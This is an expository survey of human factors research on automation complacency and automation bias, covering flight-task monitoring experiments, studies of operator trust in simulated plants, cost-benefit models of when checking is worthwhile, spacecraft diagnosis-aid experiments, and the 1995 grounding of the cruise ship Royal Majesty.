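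The scores on the other tasks don't fit this account so well. If the constant-reliability group had moved attention from the gauges to the joystick and the pumps, it should have done better at tracking and fuel management than the variable-reliability group, but it didn't. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed this result because it meant that the variable group had not neglected the other tasks in order to monitor the gauges better. It also means that any neglect of the gauges did not measurably improve the constant group's other scores. Perhaps a quick glance at the gauges takes too little time to affect a tracking score, but in that case competition between the tasks can't have forced people to miss so many failures.

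Another possible explanation is that people looked at the gauges too seldom because they were off to one side of the screen. Singh et al. (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre and repeated the experiment with 12 people. Monitoring was again poor when the automation's reliability was constant and good when it varied, and the researchers again found no trade-off with the other tasks.

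Another follow-up, which Parasuraman and Manzey describe in their review, placed the gauges over the tracking display. People steering the target were now looking at the part of the screen where the pointers were, but they still missed automation failures. Looking at the gauges too rarely can't explain those misses. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a review by Singh, Singh and colleagues, who include one of the 1993 experimenters, concludes that the problem is a failure of attention and not of scanning. This is plausible, although people may not have looked directly at a pointer that was within view.

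The same review describes experiments in which people had either 30 or 60 minutes of manual training before the automation took over. The extra half-hour did not improve their detection of automation failures, although practice might be expected to help if the problem is attention, since a well-practised task needs less of it. Telling people how they were doing did not improve detection either, although feedback had helped in some vigilance experiments. On the flight task, people who were told they had succeeded reported putting in less effort afterwards.

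### Failures that almost never happen

No real autopilot fails as often as twice in ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used the flight task with only one automation failure per session. When people also had the manual tasks to do, they were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. This resembles the vigilance decline in the clock test, even though these people were busy the whole time.

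Testing each person with a single failure yields very little data, since each operator either catches it or doesn't. But it models real supervision better than 16 faults every ten minutes, because an operator who has never seen the machine fail can't have learned how often it does.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) reports two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures. In the second, the automation failed only once in three sessions. People monitored much worse when the automation was realistically reliable, and the impairment grew as they gained experience with the system. Short experiments may therefore understate the decline over months of use, although most of the decline in the 1993 experiment happened within about 20 minutes.

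Bailey also found that the difficulty of the monitoring task was among the most important influences on performance. People did worst when they had to think about what the display meant, and their performance on those tasks also declined most as they gained experience. Thackray and Touchstone had found a similar pattern without automation. Over two hours, students without the aid became slower to find two aircraft at the same altitude, taking about 20 seconds in the first hour and 30 in the second, but they noticed the three Xs as quickly at the end as at the start.

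### Raising and lowering the task load

Comparing one task with three is a crude test of task load. The 1992 report also describes an experiment with a smaller change in load. Twenty-four people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then automation took over one task for ten minutes, then they did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. When automation did the tracking, people watched the gauges more accurately, as the multiple-task account predicts. However, this benefit faded over the four cycles. Once people had practised enough to track and watch the gauges at the same time, automating the tracking made little difference.

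A more recent study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tracked changes in workload within the same person. Participants had to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. Each one-unit rise in workload above a person's usual level made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a conflict, and a one-unit rise in fatigue made them 1.4 times less likely. Yet people who reported more workload than others did no worse. This may be because people use the rating scale differently, so one person might rate as "high" a workload that another rates as "moderate". The result also suggests that supervisors should compare an operator's workload with that operator's normal level, not with a colleague's.

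Workload ratings can mislead in another way. Singh, Tiwari and Singh found that complacency was highest when the automation's reliability was high and constant, and that people in this condition reported less workload at the end than at the start. The complacency may have caused the drop in reported workload, since people who have stopped checking the gauges have less to do.

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) had people do a tracking task while watching gauges with the help of an alarm that was 70% reliable. When the researchers made the tracking harder, people looked at the gauges less. They also trusted the alarm less, even though its reliability had not changed and they presumably needed it more. The researchers suggested that people who were too busy to watch the alarm misjudged how well it worked.

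These people trusted the alarm less but did not check it more, so someone who judged complacency by trust would have wrongly concluded that they were vigilant.

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, tried to repeat this result with 40 people. They warned half of them that poor performance would mean doing the experiment again. Overall, the harder tracking task did not change trust. Trust in the alarm's performance was slightly higher under high load than under low load among people who had been warned (48.5 against 45.2), and slightly lower among the others (42.8 against 46.3). There was moderate evidence that the warning changed the effect of load, but only weak evidence for either change on its own, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

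The harder tracking task in this experiment may not have been hard enough. The researchers doubled the frequency of the disturbance that pushed the target off centre, but people rated the workload at 51.7, compared with 49.8 for the easier version, on a scale from 6 to 126. Sato and colleagues point out that the change demanded more hand movement but not necessarily more thought. Eye movements did change a little, as people under high load were more likely to look straight back at the tracking task after checking the gauges.

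The alarm also differed from the 1993 automation in that it gave false alarms but never missed a fault. An operator could ignore the gauges until the red light came on and still respond to every fault, so the experiment provides little evidence about the failures that the 1993 operators missed. It provides more evidence about how people judge a warning that is sometimes wrong.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests a way to reconcile these results. Learning how well a machine works takes attention, so busy operators may put it off and rely on their earlier impression. If so, high load would stop trust from following the machine's performance, rather than consistently raising or lowering it. This remains untested, since people in that study had only one task.

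The evidence on trust and missed failures is just as mixed. Bailey found that people with more trust in the automation monitored it worse. The 2018 comparison of 50% and 90% reliability found that trust made little difference. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance* found that people were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each unit their trust rose above their usual level. But Bailey compared different people, while the last result compares the same person at different times. People who trust automation more may check it less in general, and the same person may report more trust when she feels in control of the task. Neither study experimentally varied trust, so it is hard to say what effect trust itself had.

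### What person and machine miss together

The detection rate of about one in three applies only to faults that the automation missed. The performance of the person and the automation together depends on how many faults both miss.

In an experiment in Morrison's collection, people monitoring constant automation caught about 35% of its failures over the first 40 minutes. According to Singh, Singh and colleagues, the automation was 87.5% reliable. It therefore missed 12.5 of every 100 engine faults. The operator caught about 4.4 of those, leaving about 8.1 undetected. People doing all three tasks by hand missed about 25 of every 100 faults.

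| Arrangement | Faults left for the person, per 100 | Faults the person catches | Faults nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation at 87.5%, nobody watching | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Automation at 87.5%, person catches 35% | 12.5 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Automation at 56.25%, person catches 33% | 43.8 | 14.4 | 29.3 |
| Person alone, with tracking and fuel tasks | 100 | 75 | 25 |

A complacent operator with good automation thus missed about a third as many faults as an attentive operator working by hand. With the poorer automation, the operator and machine together missed slightly more faults than the operator alone. If people catch 35% of the faults the machine misses, the machine must be at least 62% reliable to reduce the total number of missed faults.

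These calculations explain why an employer might accept the complacency that comes with automation, but they depend on two features of the laboratory task. First, every fault counted the same. A real machine may handle routine faults and miss unusual ones, which may do the most damage. Second, the machine's failures came one at a time. If the automation breaks down completely, the operator has to deal with all 100 faults, and the constant-reliability group was slow to recover when that happened.

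Variable reliability looks even better on this measure. Across the two levels, the automation caught about 72% of faults on average, leaving 28 in every 100 for the operator. Operators detected 82% of those, so only about five got past both, fewer than with automation that had a constant reliability of 87.5%. Designers would not deliberately make an aircraft system less reliable half the time, but some harmless kind of variation might keep people checking.

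### Returning the task to the operator

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested one such variation, a form of adaptive automation in which a task passes back and forth between person and machine as conditions change. People did the flight task for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave some of them manual control of the engine gauges for ten minutes, then automated the gauges again. One group got manual control regardless of how they were doing, and another only if they had been catching fewer than about 55% of the failures. A control group had automation throughout.

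Morrison's collection includes an early report of this work, with 18 people who were not pilots. All three groups caught about 35% of automation failures in the first 40 minutes. In the block after the manual period, the two adaptive groups caught about 60%, while the control group caught about 30%. It made no difference whether everyone got the task back or only the poor performers did. Experienced pilots benefited too.

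The improvement faded over the remaining half-hour or so. In another experiment, the researchers returned the gauges to the participants twice, in the fifth and eighth of twelve blocks, and the improvement lasted. They concluded that a designer could choose how often to return a task based on the level of monitoring needed.

It isn't clear why ten minutes of manual control improves later detection. The researchers thought it renewed people's involvement in the task. But during those ten minutes the operator also dealt with all 16 faults instead of the two the automation would have missed. As in the vigilance experiments, practice with frequent signals may have been enough to improve later detection. Manual control also interrupted the machine's steady behaviour, which might help if Langer's idea is right. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding automation failures without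 returning the task to manual control.

The detection rates don't show that people miss more faults during the manual period. People watching the gauges by hand miss 25 faults in 100, while people and automation together miss 8.1, so each ten-minute manual period lets through about 17 more faults per 100. Afterwards, people catch 60% of automation failures instead of 35%, which reduces the joint misses from 8.1 to 5 per 100, or about three fewer. The improvement would have to last at full strength for more than five blocks, or nearly an hour, to make up for the manual period, but in the experiment it faded sooner.

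Periods of manual control are harder to justify when the automation is more reliable. If the machine caught 99% of faults and people's detection rates stayed the same, it would take about 16 hours of improved monitoring to make up for the extra faults missed during ten minutes of manual control. A designer could avoid most of this loss by leaving the automation running in the background to correct any fault the operator misses. The manual period would then serve as practice for rare but important failures.

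Switching too often may also do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could hand the tracking task to the automation for two minutes at a time, and in preliminary results those with more switches performed worse. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried to time the switches better. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 students and used it to estimate how engaged each one was. For half of the students, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic based on this estimate. The other half had the same pattern of switches, regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups did equally well on every task, including detecting automation failures. Unlike the 1996 experiment, this one never had people watch the gauges by themselves.

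In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students automate the tracking for ten seconds at a time by pressing a button. Deciding when to press it gave these students a fourth task, and they managed their fuel worse and reported more workload than students who had the same switches between manual and automatic tracking without having to request them.

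## Two simulated plants: how trust forms and whether reduced checking is rational

In most of the flight-task experiments, the researchers decided when the automation ran. But operators of a real plant can often switch off a controller they doubt, and researchers can study trust through these choices. In the early 1990s John Lee, who later wrote *Trust in Automation* with Katrina See, and his doctoral supervisor Neville Moray studied such choices in a simulated pasteurisation plant.

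### How faults changed trust

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which operators ran a simulated plant with three automatic controllers. They could use the controllers or control the process by hand. Over many trials, the researchers introduced faults, and the operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

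A fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials, and trust took several more to recover after the fault had gone. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation fits this pattern, so the gap between trust and the level it is moving toward shrinks by a constant fraction in each trial. Suppose a fault lowers an operator's trust from 8 out of 10 to 5, and the gap back to 8 then shrinks by a third in each trial without a fault. She'll rate her trust at 6 after one such trial, 7.1 after three and 7.7 after six.

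In the 1992 experiment, trust did not recover fully even when the controller's reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that operators who had switched to manual control no longer saw the controller at work, so they could not tell that it had improved. If a fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

People tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take over when they trusted themselves more. For example, an operator who rates her trust at 7 and her own skill at 5 will probably leave the pump to the controller, while a colleague who also rates his trust at 7 but his skill at 9 will probably run the pump by hand. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used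 each controller. A third experiment with different faults gave a similar result, and the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. These percentages are high for a psychological model, but part of the accuracy may come from habit, because models of this type also use the recent past to predict the present, and someone who used a controller in the last trial will usually use it in the next.

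Small differences in operators' trust can grow. An operator who trusts a controller just enough to try it sees it work and trusts it more. Another, who trusts it slightly less, stays with manual control and never learns how well it works. Lee and See think this may be why people often end up using either full automation or none. Skills also fade without practice, as Bainbridge points out, so an operator who stops using manual control may lose confidence in herself and rely on the automation even more.

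In another pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See describe, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan told some participants that another person was running the pump, although the same automatic controller ran it for everyone. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when the pump performed badly, but it was more closely related to the decision to delegate among participants who knew the controller was automatic.

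### Matching trust to the machine

Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, notes that there is little research on how people develop calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two requirements beyond good calibration on average. The first is resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a leak detector's accuracy falls from 99% to 80% but the operator's trust rating falls only from 8 to 7.5, her trust has poor resolution. The second is specificity, which means that the operator trusts the right part of the machine at the right time. For example, she might trust a controller's temperature readings but not its flow readings.

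Researchers can't easily tell whether someone's trust is exactly calibrated, because trust and reliability are measured in different units. Nobody knows which point on a ten-point trust scale corresponds to a machine that works 99.9% of the time. A researcher could instead ask the operator how often she expects the machine to fail, but people learn little about rare failures from experience. A machine that fails on average once in 1,000 occasions has a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without a failure. A machine that fails twice as often still has a 14% chance. An operator who has seen no failures in that time can't tell which of these machines she has.

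She therefore needs other evidence, such as how the machine works or what its designers built it for. People do use such evidence, sometimes too readily. Lee and See describe operators who read a description of their automation's purpose and trusted it highly before they had much chance to see it perform.

An operator who has never seen a failure may also be slow to recognise one. People handle a machine's first failure worse than its later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, for instance, students were slow to notice the first pair of aircraft that their aid missed, but not the second.

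If trust controls monitoring, people who trust a machine less should watch it more. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators of the pasteurisation plant did look more often at controllers they distrusted. The evidence is much weaker for trust as a general trait. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, gave the flight task to 24 people who were not pilots and compared how well they detected automation failures with their scores on a complacency questionnaire. According to Lee and See, when the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the failures and those with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, as some research on trust between people has found.

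But in their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey report the opposite, that high scorers detected fewer failures. Parasuraman worked on both the experiment and the review, so his version is probably right, but a result that two careful reviews report in opposite directions is poor support for any theory. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) have since developed a new questionnaire, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Even a good questionnaire would measure what people say about automation in general, but whether an operator reads a particular gauge also depends on what else she has to do.

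### When a check is worth making

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this last point to object to the idea of complacency itself. Researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures. But an operator with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her attention perfectly, some failures will come and go while she is looking elsewhere.

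Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers can call an operator complacent only after showing that she looked at the machine less often than she should have, given how it behaves and what else needed her attention. If the machine rarely fails, the right rate may be very low. They called monitoring at the right rate "eutactic". By this standard, the 33% detection rate in the 1993 flight task doesn't establish complacency, because it doesn't show how often people should have looked at the gauges. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word's tone, writing that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

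Some simple arithmetic shows how rare checking can be sensible. Checking a machine's output pays if

probability of a failure × loss from an unnoticed failure > cost of the check

Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong, and an unnoticed mistake takes 5,000 minutes to fix. Checking an output then saves an average of 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 minutes of repair work. If a check takes one minute, the operator should check every output. If she is so busy that each check takes six minutes, counting the delay to her other work, she should stop checking, even though the machine is no more reliable and mistakes take just as long to fix.

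Over 10,000 outputs, she can expect about ten mistakes. Checking every output would take 60,000 minutes, at six minutes each, while checking none would require 50,000 minutes of repairs. The busy operator who never checks therefore saves 10,000 minutes, even though she misses every failure and an experimenter who scored only her detection rate would rate her the worst monitor possible.

The example assumes that a check always reveals a mistake and prevents the entire loss, and that nothing else would reveal the mistake. It also assumes that every output is equally likely to be wrong and that the operator knows this probability. Only the average loss is assumed to matter, so one disaster is no worse than many small delays that add up to the same total. The example also assumes that the operator weighs the loss as heavily as the people who would suffer it, and that checking has no side benefits,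 such as keeping her in practice.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful in safety-critical work. If the true failure rate is two in 1,000, a check is worth ten minutes, enough to justify it even when she is busy, but she could not tell which rate she faces from 1,000 correct outputs in a row. The machine may also be most likely to fail when she is busy, because an unusual event can overwhelm the automation and its operator at the same time. And when the loss falls on passengers or patients, the time the operator saves for herself is a poor guide to how often she should check.

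With a gauge, the operator has to decide how often to look. Suppose a look costs her c minutes, failures begin at an average rate of λ per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs k minutes of repair work. If she looks every T minutes, a failure lasts T/2 minutes on average before she finds it. Her total cost per minute is

c/T + λkT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λk).

Suppose a machine fails once every 10,000 minutes, each look at it takes the operator one minute from her other work, and each minute of delay in noticing a failure adds five minutes of repair work. The best interval between looks is then 63 minutes. If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises tenfold, to more than ten hours. The operator will then take ten times as long to notice each failure, even though she is monitoring as well as anyone could. If she is busier and each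 look at the original machine takes six minutes from her other work, the best interval rises from 63 minutes to 155.

People adjust how often they look to what they are watching. TU Delft's lecture slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior* summarise work by John Senders, who found that monitoring depends more on the signal itself than on how a display presents it. The important property is bandwidth, the frequency of the signal's fastest changes. In theory, an observer has to read a signal at twice its bandwidth to follow it completely. The slides give a fitted line for the actual looking rate, which is 1.34 times the bandwidth plus 0.17. On that line, people look at slow gauges more often than they need to and at fast ones less often. A gauge that automation holds steady changes very slowly, so an operator who has learned how it behaves has little reason to look at it often.

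*Attention and complacency* argued that people's monitoring should be compared with an optimum, and *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated one for a flight task like the 1993 one. The model penalized poor divisions of attention. Unlike in the formula above, its best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so the optimum depends heavily on how a model weights checks and missed failures. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored inefficiently compared with this optimum, as the complacency researchers would expect. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have taken them further from the optimum. They may have improved because they were learning an unfamiliar task, in which case inexperience could also explain some of their poor monitoring at the start.

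### Counting checks in a simulated spacecraft

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin answered the objection with a task for which they could list exactly which checks an operator needed to make. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could accept the diagnosis immediately or first check it against the tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. These readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the computer could record every check.

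The team published two experiments with this task in 2008. In one, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In the other, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not made all the checks needed to verify it. People checked less if they had never seen the aid fail, for example in training. Only a minority of those who made every necessary check followed the wrong advice, so the errors seemed to come more from incomplete checking than from misjudging conflicting evidence.

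Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, complicated that conclusion. In their first experiment, they divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second group's aid gave a diagnosis, the third group's also listed what to do, and the fourth group's carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. Everyone also had to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

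The students trained for a day and passed a test on how to identify every fault. The researchers told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. All four groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed a nineteenth.

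Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. The share was 43% for the aid that only diagnosed, 50% for the one that also gave advice and 36% for the one that did the repair, but these differences were not significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it wasn't unusually hard.

Skipped checks could not explain most of these errors. On average, students made 93.5% of the necessary checks while the aid was working properly, and this share did not fall over the three blocks. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as learning to check efficiently. Of the 18 students who followed the aid when it went wrong, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect its mistake.

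The computer log showed that students who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it moved through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the evidence without taking it in.

In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. This time only 11 people followed the wrong advice. Six had skipped necessary checks. The other five had opened every reading, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the reading was much lower. Their error resembles pilots'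 false memories of confirming evidence. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

Four people are too few to show how common this kind of inattention is. But their results, together with the timing data from the first experiment, give good reason to doubt that a logged check or an eye movement proves that an operator was monitoring.

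Despite these errors, the aid improved diagnosis overall. In the first experiment, the unaided group diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly during the three middle blocks. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, and 57% of these students diagnosed the nineteenth correctly, for an overall rate of about 98%. If those rates also held for a less accurate aid, it would have to be right about 79% of the time to match the unaided group.

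### Which checks were worth their cost?

Manzey and colleagues borrowed the word "eutactic" from Moray and Inagaki, but their standard was the number of checks needed to establish whether a diagnosis was right. Moray and Inagaki wanted to know how much checking was worthwhile, which also depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake does.

A mistake in the simulation may have lost the operator little time. A wrong repair wasted the minute it took, and the operator had to control the system by hand until a correct one was finished. If this lost two minutes in all, a complete check of an aid that was wrong once in 19 diagnoses would prevent an average loss of about six seconds. The check required two to four readings and, for the hardest faults, two trial adjustments to the system as well. If each reading took four seconds, even the shortest check would take eight seconds,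 and an operator who cared only about time would have skipped it. If a wrong repair would delay a real crew by an hour, the same check would prevent an average loss of more than three minutes.

By the first calculation, students who made over 90% of the necessary checks were checking too much. They had good reasons to, since the researchers had told them to check and presumably wanted them to treat the spacecraft as real. Making every necessary check is a reasonable standard under those instructions, but a missed check was not necessarily a mistake, and the same standard may not suit a busy control room.

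People seemed to check less when checking took more work. In the first experiment, they made 97.6% of the checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium difficulty and 91.1% for the hardest. Most of the students whose aid carried out repairs opened the readings even for the hardest faults but tended to skip the trial adjustments, which took the most work.

Results from an earlier version of the task suggest the same. Lorenz and colleagues gave some participants an aid that started each repair after a fixed interval unless they vetoed it. These participants spent more time checking than those who had to start each repair themselves. Since confirming quickly would not have made the repair start any sooner, they lost almost no time by checking during the wait. However, Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the comparison hard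 to interpret.

The behaviour of the people who looked without seeing is harder to explain as a rational choice. They spent time on the check and learned nothing from it, whereas someone who had decided that a check wasn't worthwhile should have skipped it. The students seem not to have known that their checks were failing, since they reported readings that were not there. A defender of the rational view might answer that a shallow look saved mental effort and still satisfied the instructions, but an operator who doesn't know that she is taking nothing in can't judge whether to check properly.

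### Two feedback loops

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings in a model that explains complacency and most automation bias in terms of attention. How much attention operators give to checking depends on their attitudes, the automation's reliability and consistency, and their situation, including workload and competing tasks. Operators who give checking too little attention may skip checks or make them without taking in the result, and neither lapse has a visible effect while the automation is right.

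Trust and checking affect each other through two feedback loops. In the first, the aid gives good advice, so the operator trusts it more and puts less effort into checking. Nothing bad happens, and the saved effort rewards her for checking less, so she cuts back further, a process known as learned carelessness. In the second, the operator notices that the automation has failed, trusts it less and checks more carefully. With a highly reliable machine, the first loop occurs every day and the second very rarely.

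Manzey and colleagues tested both loops in their second experiment. All 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs, and all of them received a wrong diagnosis at the end. Half received five correct diagnoses before it, and half received 20. Some students in each half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the beginning.

An early failure made students less likely to follow the wrong advice at the end (2 of 44 did, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not experienced one). Among those who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, students with an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks and the others 92.0%, with no significant difference in the time they took. Trust in the early-failure group dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed near its peak even as their trust recovered, so a trust rating taken late in the session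 would have been a poor guide to how carefully they were working.

There was much less evidence of growing carelessness. Students who had not seen a failure trusted the aid more as it kept working, but they did not significantly reduce their necessary checks. They also made no more errors after a longer run of good advice, as 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are small, and two hours may be too short for a habit to form. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years. Bailey's flight experiments, where monitoring got worse over several sessions, are better evidence for the first loop.

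The benefit of experiencing a failure suggests that trainers should let operators see their automation fail before they depend on it. This benefit also fits the cost-benefit account, because someone who has seen one wrong diagnosis in six will expect more errors than someone who has seen none in five. For the same reason, operators who see a failure in every practice session may conclude that a very reliable machine is unreliable, and spend time checking it that would be better spent on other work. Trainers could reduce that risk by telling operators how often the machine fails in real use and using the practice failures to show what a failure looks like.

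## The grounding of the Royal Majesty: a deviation unnoticed for 34 hours

In June 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed on the way from Bermuda to Boston, and the ship drifted off its route at about half a nautical mile an hour. This gave the officers much less to notice than the failures in the laboratory experiments, which began at a definite moment, when a pointer shifted on its scale or an aid gave a wrong diagnosis. On the second evening the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

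The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. But that figure covers the whole voyage. The satellite signal failed about an hour after departure, so the error lasted a little over 33 hours.

### A loose cable

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. About half an hour later the navigator compared the positions given by the ship's GPS and Loran-C receivers, and they agreed to within about a mile. GPS uses satellite signals, while Loran-C used signals from radio stations on land and was less accurate far from the coast.

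At 12:52 pm the GPS receiver lost its signal. The cable to its antenna lay unsecured across the roof of the bridge and had begun to pull out of its connector. The signal came back at 1:09 pm and was lost permanently about three minutes later. The NTSB could not establish whether someone had tripped over the cable.

The receiver then switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The receiver took the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from an instrument called the speed log. It did not allow for the wind and current that were pushing the ship west-south-west.

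The receiver marked the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch. From then on its screen showed "SOL" and "DR", which meant it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew these codes, but all testified that they hadn't seen them on this voyage. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), who retold the accident from the crew's point of view in *On Your Watch*, note that the letters were about a sixth of the size of the position digits, on a receiver behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The receiver could have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

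The officers mostly worked at a console at the front of the bridge, which had an autopilot and a radar screen with a map laid over it. The autopilot used GPS positions to correct for wind and current. The receiver labelled every position it sent as valid or invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the label. Asaf Degani explains in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, a chapter of his book *Taming HAL*, that other makers' receivers sent blank positions or stopped sending when they lost the satellites. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions. So the autopilot accepted the receiver's estimated positions and stopped correcting for the drift.

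### Why the alarms stayed silent

The autopilot did have a check on the GPS. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the two positions differed by more than 200 metres. But it used the same gyrocompass and speed log as the receiver. Once the satellite signal had gone, the positions were:

true position = last satellite position + measured travel + drift

GPS receiver's position = last satellite position + measured travel

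autopilot's position = last satellite position + measured travel

The difference between the last two is zero, however far the ship has drifted. With the ship drifting at half a nautical mile an hour, a comparison with an independent position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes.

Half of the other checks on the bridge had a similar weakness.

| Check | What it compared | Could it reveal the drift? |
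|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | GPS position and autopilot's own estimate | No, both came from the same instruments |
| Off-track alarm | GPS position and planned route | No, the autopilot kept the GPS position on the route |
| Hourly plot on the paper chart | GPS position and planned route | No, for the same reason |
| Radar map | GPS position and planned route | No, for the same reason |
| Loran-C | Radio position and GPS position | Yes, for most of the voyage |
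| Depth alarm | Water under the ship and a set minimum | Yes, near the shoals, but its minimum was zero |
| Buoys, lights and radar echoes | Surroundings and chart | Yes, near land |

The officers copied the positions for the captain's required hourly plots from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map, even though the plotting looked like a manual check on the electronics. An officer might easily have taken the quiet alarm, the ship's position on the map and the pencil marks on the chart for three independent pieces of evidence, when all three depended on the same GPS data.

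Experience had also taught the officers to expect obvious signs of GPS trouble. Until the company moved the antenna in February 1995, the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes. When this happened, the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. This time the receiver switched smoothly from satellite positions to estimates, so a complete loss of signal caused less disturbance than a poor signal had.

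### Slow deviations and sudden failures

At the ship's speed, a sideways drift of half a knot changes its path by only about two degrees. The ship held its heading and speed, and each hourly position was consistent with the one before. An operator watching for changes would not notice a deviation like this. She can detect it only by comparing the machine's output with something outside the machine.

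Vigilance decline is therefore a poor explanation for the first day. Three officers took turns over nine watches, and each came to the bridge fresh several times without noticing anything. If they plotted the position every hour, they read the GPS screen about 33 times while it showed "SOL" and "DR". Like some of the students in the spacecraft experiment, they looked at the right instrument but missed the important information. But they had gone to the screen to copy two numbers, which looked the same as usual.

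A slow deviation leaves more time for a check than a sudden failure does. People in the 1993 flight task had ten seconds to notice a fault. On the Royal Majesty, after about two hours, the gap between the GPS and Loran-C positions would have exceeded their normal disagreement of up to a mile, and it kept growing. Degani puts the error at 14 miles by 5 pm on the second day. A careful comparison of the two positions at almost any time in the last 30 hours would have exposed the error.

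Lützhöft and Dekker answer that it is hard to judge an error from two sets of coordinates without plotting both. That is a fair point for the first few hours, but by the second evening the two receivers should have differed by about 20 minutes of longitude, compared with the usual one or two at most.

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 pm and 6 pm that day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. The ship was about 14 miles to the west of the GPS position, and the investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

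### What the officers saw near land

As the ship approached the coast, the officers expected to enter a pair of marked traffic lanes leading to Boston. The captain asked the chief officer to tell him when he saw the first buoy, BA. At about 6:45 pm an echo appeared on the radar exactly where the map showed BA. The echo almost certainly came from a different buoy, AR, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from BA. By coincidence, the ship was off course by nearly the same distance in the same direction.

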